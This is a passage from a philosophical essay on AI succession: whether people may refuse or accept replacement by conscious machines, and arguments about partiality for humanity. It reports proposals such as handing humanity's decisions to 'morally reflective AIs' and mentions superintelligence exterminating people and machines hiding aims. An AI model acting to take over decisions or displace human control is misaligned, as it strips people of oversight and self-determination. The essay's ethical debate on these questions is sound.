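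They suggest that such machines might not be so different from us, citing an experiment by Mei and colleagues in which ChatGPT-4 resembled human participants in its answers to a personality questionnaire and its behaviour in tests of trust and cooperation. But the experiment measured behaviour, and Glannon's question about value depends more on whether anyone is having experiences. If nobody is, the "witnesses" are more like a library with no readers left. Restarting life would be worth much more, but only if it worked.

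In another commentary, *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Erler (2024) worries that the plan accepts extinction too quickly and might divert effort from preventing it. He grants that having no plan for the worst case could be irresponsible, but he finds a gap in this one. Lavazza and Vilaça had suggested that a network of successors might stop a hostile superintelligence from interfering with the plan. Erler replies that we would then expect the network to be able to stop the superintelligence from exterminating people too. If the network couldn't stop it, the plan would depend on the superintelligence choosing not to interfere after it had killed everyone.

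Erler also asks how many of us would want extra years of life as something like a sleepwalker, even if we used them to finish a great novel that no conscious being would ever read. He thinks few would, and for similar reasons he doubts that unconscious successors would have much value. The case for their value is much stronger if they are conscious. If they also continued particular people's memories and desires in the right way, those people might survive the end of their species, which Erler calls a "benign" form of extinction. For anyone who wants successors as insurance against extinction, then, learning how to make and recognise a conscious machine matters more than copying anyone's habits.

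### What would be bad about extinction by AI?

Philosophers also disagree about what makes extinction bad. Émile Torres (2025) sorts their views into three groups. On equivalence views, extinction is only as bad as the suffering and early deaths it involves. A superintelligence that killed everyone would cause the worst possible catastrophe, but one that persuaded everyone by honest argument not to have children would do nothing bad. Further-loss views also count the value of everything that would have followed, such as happy lives and unfinished science, so extinction through honest persuasion could still be a tragedy. Pro-extinctionists think a world without people would be better than the present one, usually because people suffer so much or do so much damage to nature. Nearly all of them still condemn killing people to bring this about.

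Like the pro-extinctionists, Shiller recommends human extinction, but he wants better lives to replace ours, whereas they are content with no replacement. Someone with a further-loss view might agree with him if conscious machines could carry on most of what she values. Some philosophers even define "humanity" to include artificial descendants with comparable moral status, so they wouldn't count complete replacement as human extinction.

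In *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, Vilaça (2026) objects that Torres's article accuses philosophers and bioethicists of neglecting the subject but doesn't review their work. Vilaça's own Google Scholar searches found 259 and 174 results, though these counts don't measure quality. Vilaça also thinks Torres relies on an imaginary superintelligence and may have fallen for what he and Agar call a "charismatic" threat, which draws attention away from dangers with more evidence behind them. This warning is sensible for governments with limited budgets, but it matters less for comparing moral views, because an improbable example can still show where they differ.

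His remaining complaint is about a footnote in which Torres objects to the "digital eugenics" that Lavazza and Vilaça explore. Vilaça answers that they never proposed to do away with biology and were discussing what to do if humanity were already doomed. He is right about that, since a successor that arrives after people have died of something else has not displaced anyone. But "eugenics" better fits the part of their proposal that asks whether criminals should have copies and whether the young should come first. Choosing whose traits deserve to continue is close to what the old eugenicists wanted.

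### Replacement by force and by consent

Personists can condemn forced replacement without appealing to the species, because everyone the machines killed would be a person with a right to life. Harris says that nothing can compensate a victim for her death, so the happiness of her successors wouldn't make up for it. Forced replacement would therefore be wrong even if the successors were wiser and kinder than anyone alive. The same reasoning protects conscious machine persons, so humans who regretted making them would be wrong to delete them to get the planet back.

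Replacement can be forced without any killing. A government that secretly made people infertile would violate their rights, and so would machines that bought up the farmland and left people unable to feed a family. Deception would also invalidate consent. If a company told the public that its machines were happy when it knew they felt nothing, people who agreed to be replaced by happy successors would not have consented to being replaced by those machines.

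But a succession as gentle as the one Jonas opposed would not wrong any person if people chose it freely and knew, as well as anyone can, that the machines were conscious. A personist might be sad about it and wish people had chosen otherwise, but she couldn't say they owed it to humanity to have more children.

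## May humans refuse successors simply because humanity is theirs?

People who refused a gentle succession could say simply that they are human and want there to be more human beings. They wouldn't have to claim that they owed anything to humanity, or that machines would make poor use of the future. Similarly, a woman might refuse to sell her grandmother's house to a family who would enjoy it more, without thinking it is the best house in the street.

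Partiality for humanity is an attitude of this kind on a much larger scale. It doesn't depend on the claim that human nature is especially good, which gave Fukuyama and Kass so much trouble, so a list of human faults doesn't refute it. But some attachments to one's own kind are ugly. An employer who hires only people of his own race can also say that he is favoring his own kind, so anyone who defends partiality for humanity has to explain how it differs.

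### Williams and the burning building

Bernard Williams defended a preference for human beings in *The Human Prejudice*, a 2006 essay published three years after his death. He thought that human beings are important from the human point of view, and that human beings are the ones asking the question. In his view, the old humanist tradition was wrong to suppose that they also have some definite importance in the universe, because there is no cosmic point of view from which anything could be important.

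In Williams's main example, someone tells us that human beings are trapped in a burning building, and we send all the help we can without asking what they are like. He concluded that "it's a human being" can be a basic reason, with no further reason behind it. He also warned that hoping to improve humanity can come dangerously close to hating it.

In *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, the liberal critics Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) answer with a variation Savulescu had used before. Suppose we hear that the human beings in the building are all permanently unconscious. They think far fewer people would then want to send all the help available, and that Williams's example works only because we assume those inside are persons. Firefighters would probably still go in for patients in a coma, and Pugh and colleagues allow in a note that some readers would want to spend something on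 the rescue. But if this rescue seems less urgent than the original, being human can't have been the whole reason for the urgency.

### Cohen on keeping what we have

G. A. Cohen, a political philosopher of the left, defended a conservative attitude to value in an essay published in 2011, after his death. He favoured a "bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something more valuable could take its place. Pugh and colleagues illustrate the two forms it takes:

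- **Particular valuing.** Suppose that builders could put up a grander version of the Great Pyramid, but only on the same spot, so they would have to destroy the old one. Someone who values the existing pyramid, and not just the amount of beauty in it, has a reason to stop them.
- **Personal valuing.** A family keeps a dining table that is barely usable because a much-loved relative built it. The table has little or no value apart from the family's relation to it.

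Cohen thought there was a reason to preserve human beings because they have a certain kind of value, and a further reason for us to do so: "that they are us". Even if genetic treatment could remove traits such as envy, he wouldn't want it to remove all our bad features, partly because they belong to the package that makes us the creatures we cherish. He conceded that a big enough gain could justify replacing something valuable, but thought it would then be fitting to mourn what was lost.

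Savulescu suspects that refusing successors simply because humanity is ours is status quo bias. But Bostrom and Ord's reversal test for that bias wouldn't find it in the family that keeps its old table, because the family knows that the shops sell better ones.

A more serious difficulty is that people, unlike pyramids, die. Finneron-Burns points out in *‘Humanity’* that we can preserve the Great Sphinx without making more sphinxes, whereas a forest lasts only if new trees replace the old ones. Humanity is like the forest. If we valued only the particular people alive today, we could look after them until they died, and it wouldn't matter who came next. Particular valuing gives Cohen a reason for having more people only if he values humanity itself as something that continues through the generations. That is close to giving the species normative standing, which personists reject. Personal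 valuing avoids this problem, because a family can want to keep a table without believing that tables have any standing. So "they are us" is the more useful of Cohen's two reasons.

### Agar and what is good for us

Nicholas Agar, in *Humanity's End* (2010), reaches a similar position by asking what is good for people. His view, which he calls species-relativism, is that experiences and ways of living rightly valued by members of one species may have no value for members of another. A posthuman could therefore have good reason to be glad of her life while we had no reason to want one like it. Similarly, someone who loves singing in the village choir needn't wish for richer music that she could never follow.

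Species-relativism would explain why many people are unmoved by descriptions of blissful machines. It gives less reason to refuse successors who resemble us. Shiller's artificial minds fall in love and write novels, so what is good for them would be much the same as what is good for people. We also often care about good things we can't share, as a deaf father may be delighted that his daughter loves music. If machines took pleasure in mathematics that no human could understand, that might be a weak reason for humans to make way for them, but it would still be a reason.

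### The human and the alien

Pugh and colleagues criticize the case against enhancement, but they try to build the best version of it from a kind of partiality that most people already accept. Suppose you can save either two strangers drowning on one side of a pier or your brother drowning on the other. Most people think you may save your brother, but they wouldn't accept shared race or sex as a reason to save one person instead of two. Pugh and colleagues think the difference is that your relationship with your brother is valuable for its own sake.

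They then describe two more fires. In the first, a permanently unconscious human being is in one room, and a benevolent extraterrestrial with all the capacities of a person is in another. You have time to save only one. They think you must save the alien, simply because of her value as a person. In the second, both are persons but only one is human. They think it is at least plausible that you may choose the human. The value of persons can't explain why, because it is the same for both, so the reason has to come from your relation to the human.

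But the human in the second fire may be a complete stranger. Pugh and colleagues suggest that a shared history connects you to that stranger. Only human beings took part in the biological and cultural history in which they developed the capacities that make them persons. Chimpanzees share some of our earlier biological history, but not that part.

In a companion paper, *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement*, the same three philosophers borrow from Thomas Hurka's defence of partiality towards fellow citizens. Hurka thinks such partiality depends on both a shared history and the good that came of it. Two former SS soldiers share a history, but it was evil and gives neither a reason to favour the other. A perfect copy of a man's wife would have all her good qualities, but he would have no history with the copy. Citizens who have never met may still have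 created a health service together. Humanity has likewise produced science, art and a great deal of happiness, and Pugh and colleagues take the common view that this outweighs the evil it has done.

They conclude that partiality for humanity gives only very weak reasons, which count once we have done what we owe to all persons. It can break the tie between the human and the alien. If there were two aliens in the other room, it presumably couldn't justify leaving them there to save the human, though you might be allowed to leave two strangers to save your brother. They also admit that John Cottingham and Samuel Scheffler, two philosophers whose work on partiality they use, doubt that partiality can extend to a whole species.

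Yet in the companion paper they say that if we had to choose between saving humanity and an alien civilisation of greater objective value, we might be permitted to save humanity, at least up to a point. It is puzzling that such a weak reason could permit us to give up the more valuable civilisation. One explanation is that saving humanity would also save nearly everything else we care about, including our families, our languages and our unfinished projects.

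To separate these attachments from species, suppose that some humans had left Earth 50,000 years ago and never made contact again, while the rest of us had traded songs and medicines with alien neighbours for the last five centuries. If we could save only one group, many people would probably want to save the neighbours. That suggests a shared life matters more than a shared species. Pugh and colleagues could accept this, since they agree with Jeff McMahan that belonging to the same species isn't significant in itself.

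### Is it a prejudice like racism?

Peter Singer popularised the word "speciesism" for favouring one's own species, which he considers a bias of the same sort as racism and sexism. Williams thought the human prejudice had a different structure, because people who rescue a human being offer no reason beyond the fact that it is a human being. Racists and sexists, when they think about it at all, offer a further reason, such as that the people they look down on are less intelligent, and these reasons are false.

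Pugh and colleagues reply that a racist could also stop giving reasons and just say that whiteness matters to him. That would not make his view any more defensible. They also explain why "it's a human being" has seemed to need no defence. Everyone who can understand those words is human and benefits from the preference, so no outsider has ever asked us to justify it, as women and black people did with sexism and racism.

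Williams's argument is awkward to use against artificial successors, because a machine that was a person would understand it and could ask why being human mattered so much. "It just does" might have been a good enough answer when only humans could ask the question.

An appeal to a valuable relationship is a better answer. A racist can also appeal to history, and say that white people built the cathedrals together, but he shares a history with the people he excludes too. Black and white people have the same ancestors, developed the same capacities to speak and reason, and often built the same cities, so he has to ignore a real relationship. Someone who favours a human over an alien from another galaxy ignores no such relationship. Even then, the relationship between humans would only justify favouring the human to break a tie, and wouldn't permit anyone to cheat the alien or refuse her a job.

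### From enhancement to replacement

Pugh and colleagues conclude that partiality gives us little reason to oppose enhancement. First, duties to persons override it. If people needed moral enhancement to avoid destroying themselves, as Savulescu and Persson fear, keeping them safe would matter more than keeping them as they are. Second, many enhancements preserve what we value about being human. Ageing takes away people's memory, eyesight and movement, so a drug that slowed it would help them keep much of what they cherish. Pugh and colleagues quote their earlier paper, which says that enhancement aims "to improve human nature rather than to simply replace it wholesale".

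They weren't discussing AI, but it is a small step to infer that neither reason helps someone who wants machines to replace humanity. Such a person can't claim only to be improving us, and usually can't claim to be protecting persons either, because having successors wouldn't make the people alive now any safer. The exception is a plan like Lavazza and Vilaça's, which has successors ready in case humanity is already doomed. Partiality toward humanity hardly counts against such a plan.

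The weakness of partiality also matters less here, because declining to build a machine doesn't deprive any machine of its life, whereas saving the human from the fire leaves the alien to die. In the companion paper, Pugh and colleagues imagine a bioconservative who makes this point about all choices over what sort of beings to create. The bioconservative says that partiality can give us reason to refuse to replace humans with superior "post-humans", even when the change would be a clear benefit from an impartial point of view, and Pugh and colleagues comment that this "seems right".

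That is a large concession from Savulescu, whose principle of procreative beneficence seemed to recommend artificial children. The concession is consistent with the principle, since partiality could be one of the reasons that outweigh it. Being slightly happier than people would then not be enough to justify choosing the machines. If the machines' lives were vastly better, Shiller would still choose them, and Cohen's concession suggests that he might have agreed, with regret.

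Once machine persons existed, people would owe them what they owe any person, and partiality toward humans might at most justify giving a human the last place in a lifeboat. Anyone who wants to keep the future human may therefore do much more to that end before such machines exist than afterwards.

Partiality also leaves room for much slow change. The companion paper compares humanity with a single person. A woman of eighty may remember nothing of being six, but she remembers being forty, and at forty she remembered being six, which on some theories is enough to make her the same person. Similarly, people might change a little in each generation until their descendants were nothing like us but were still connected to us by an unbroken history. Pugh and colleagues think partiality counts against sudden transformations but not against gradual ones like this.

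AI succession could take this route if people gradually merged with machines. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander doubts that they will. He says surgeons could have implanted guns in people's arms, but that this was always a terrible idea. He also cites chess, where for about ten years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a program could beat a program alone, but today the grandmaster adds nothing. If the same happens in other kinds of work, machines will take over from people without the two having merged. A succession through falling birth rates might take three centuries, but it would still be a replacement, because people would remain human until the last of them died.

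### What would people be keeping?

Partiality for humanity requires some idea of what humanity is. Finneron-Burns describes three futures in which *Homo sapiens* survives but, she thinks, humanity doesn't. In one, a catastrophe leaves a few people who can feed themselves but never rebuild the population. In another, a virus takes away everyone's ability to reason. In the third, every human life is wretched. If these futures seem about as bad as extinction, then people who want humanity to continue want more than the survival of *Homo sapiens*.

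If only humanity's abilities and achievements matter, machines could continue humanity without us. Toby Ord and Nick Bostrom both define "humanity" broadly enough to allow this. Finneron-Burns draws on Williams to argue that it matters to us that human beings do the science and make the music, because we feel kinship with our own kind, even though it may not matter from the point of view of the cosmos. She therefore defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, and counts complete replacement by AI as the end of it.

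She adds that, on her account, intelligent life continuing without humans is no better than humans dying out and leaving nothing. This doesn't follow from partiality. A mother who would save her own child before her neighbour's still cares whether the neighbour's child lives. Someone who wants a human future above all can still think that, if humanity has to end, leaving behind conscious machines that enjoy Mozart would be better than leaving an empty planet.

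### Would machines share our history?

Pugh and colleagues base partiality toward humans on history, so a defender of succession can ask whether language models have a part in that history. On their account, dogs don't, despite living with us for thousands of years, because they didn't help develop the capacities that make us persons. Language models are a less obvious case because they acquire their abilities from human writing, so any reasoning they can do comes from the history that Pugh and colleagues consider special.

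Learning from a history isn't the same as taking part in it. No machine helped to invent writing or abolish the slave trade, but neither did a newborn baby. The baby enters human history because her parents are human and because people will bring her up in it. A machine could have only the upbringing, but in families upbringing is often enough, since an adopted child belongs as fully as any other.

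Hurka's example of the copied wife suggests that a newly trained machine would lack a shared history with humans. The copy could describe the honeymoon in detail, but she wasn't on it. A machine might likewise write movingly about the Black Death without having lost anything to it. If people and conscious machines spent three hundred years working together, arguing and going to each other's funerals, they would have a real history in common, and people's partiality might reasonably extend to the machines. If the machines felt nothing, the relationship would be one-sided, more like a diarist's with her diary.

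But even a long shared history wouldn't make humans replaceable. Parents who come to love an adopted second child as much as their first don't decide they can do without the first. The machines would also have a history of living with humans, which would give them a reason to want human company.

### Page, Musk and the "successionists"

At Elon Musk's 44th birthday celebration in 2015, the Google co-founder Larry Page accused him of being a "specieist" who preferred humans to the digital life forms of the future. "Well, yes, I am pro-human," Musk replied. *Should The Future Be Human?* quotes this exchange from a Business Insider report. It also quotes a website for effective accelerationism, a movement that wants to speed up technological progress. The site professes "no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure". By 2026 the quarrel had spread well beyond Silicon Valley,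 and Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) called for a new humanism before the "AI successionists" won.

If partiality rests on relationships rather than feelings alone, it can give reasons even to people who don't feel it. A son who feels nothing for the father who brought him up still has some reason to visit him in hospital, and Page has a history with the rest of humanity whether or not it moves him. But Pugh and colleagues mostly claim that partiality makes it permissible to favour humans, and only mention that some people would call it a duty. If everyone came to feel as the accelerationists do and agreed to die out, a permission to favour humans wouldn't show that they had wronged anybody. It does defend those who still want human children against the charge of selfishness or bigotry.

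Some opponents of succession say online that they prefer their own kind as they prefer their own family, and that biology gave them both preferences. Others answer that biology also gives people an urge to hurt their rivals, which they are right to resist. Fukuyama's appeal to natural desires met the same objection. But on reflection, most people can endorse love of family much more easily than an urge to hurt rivals.

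A second reply is that humans ten thousand years from now may be as foreign to us as any machine. Even so, they will be connected to us by a line of parents and children in which each generation knew the next. Partiality also has limits: it permits people to keep what is theirs but gives them no right to what belongs to others. You may save your brother before a stranger, for example, but you may not push the stranger into the water to make room for him. So humans can refuse successors because humanity is theirs, without the same reasoning entitling AI companies to build successors or machines to take over.

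Alexander could side with either Page or Musk, depending on what the machines were like. He would want them to be conscious, to be separate individuals, and to care about things like art and philosophy. Even then he feels some resistance, which he explores by imagining an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take the Earth. The aliens are more advanced and presumably have hopes and dreams too. He bets that even Page would side with the humans, and asks whether it was racist of Native Americans not to want English colonists to wipe them out.

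It wasn't, but the example doesn't need partiality. Alexander more or less recognises this when he says that the basic rights to life, liberty and property settle it. An impartial visitor from a third planet ought to side with the humans too, because the fleet is coming to murder them. Williams imagined a harder case, in which wise and benevolent aliens had concluded that this part of the universe would be better without us. He thought the only question left would be which side you were on. Even then, we could appeal to our rights if the aliens meant to remove us by force. But if they only asked us politely to stop having children, and offered to look after us in our old age, no one's rights would be at risk, and people who refused would be relying on partiality. Shiller proposes roughly this, with machines in place of the aliens. Alexander says he would be most willing to accept replacement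 by AI if it didn't come by force.

One proposal stops short of succession by keeping humanity but handing its decisions to AIs. The blogger Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that machines could become more virtuous than people, much cleverer, and able to make decisions too fast for humans. He wants them to reflect on ethics and change their minds rather than simply preserve the values of the 2020s, which he expects to contain serious mistakes, as earlier societies' values did. He would wait for strong evidence that the machines weren't hiding other aims and had handled less important decisions well. He also discussed with Forethought, where he had been a visiting scholar, whether people should be able to take control back.

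Bentham's Bulldog answers the complaint that this would disenfranchise humans by arguing that nearly all future sentient beings will probably be digital, so good decisions by AI could benefit billions of them for every human who lost a say. If those minds already existed, this would be a strong argument, and partiality toward humans would be far too weak to answer it. But people still have to decide how many of those minds there will be, and the minds' interests can't justify giving up that decision, just as a town can't justify giving up its vote by citing the interests of a million newcomers it hasn't yet agreed to invite.

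He also offers a compromise, in which humans keep full control of the solar system and a large share of resources while the machines direct the rest of the universe. Someone who is partial to humanity has good reason to consider this, since favoring one's own family doesn't entitle anyone to the whole country. The risk is that humans would have no way to enforce the agreement if the machines changed their minds.
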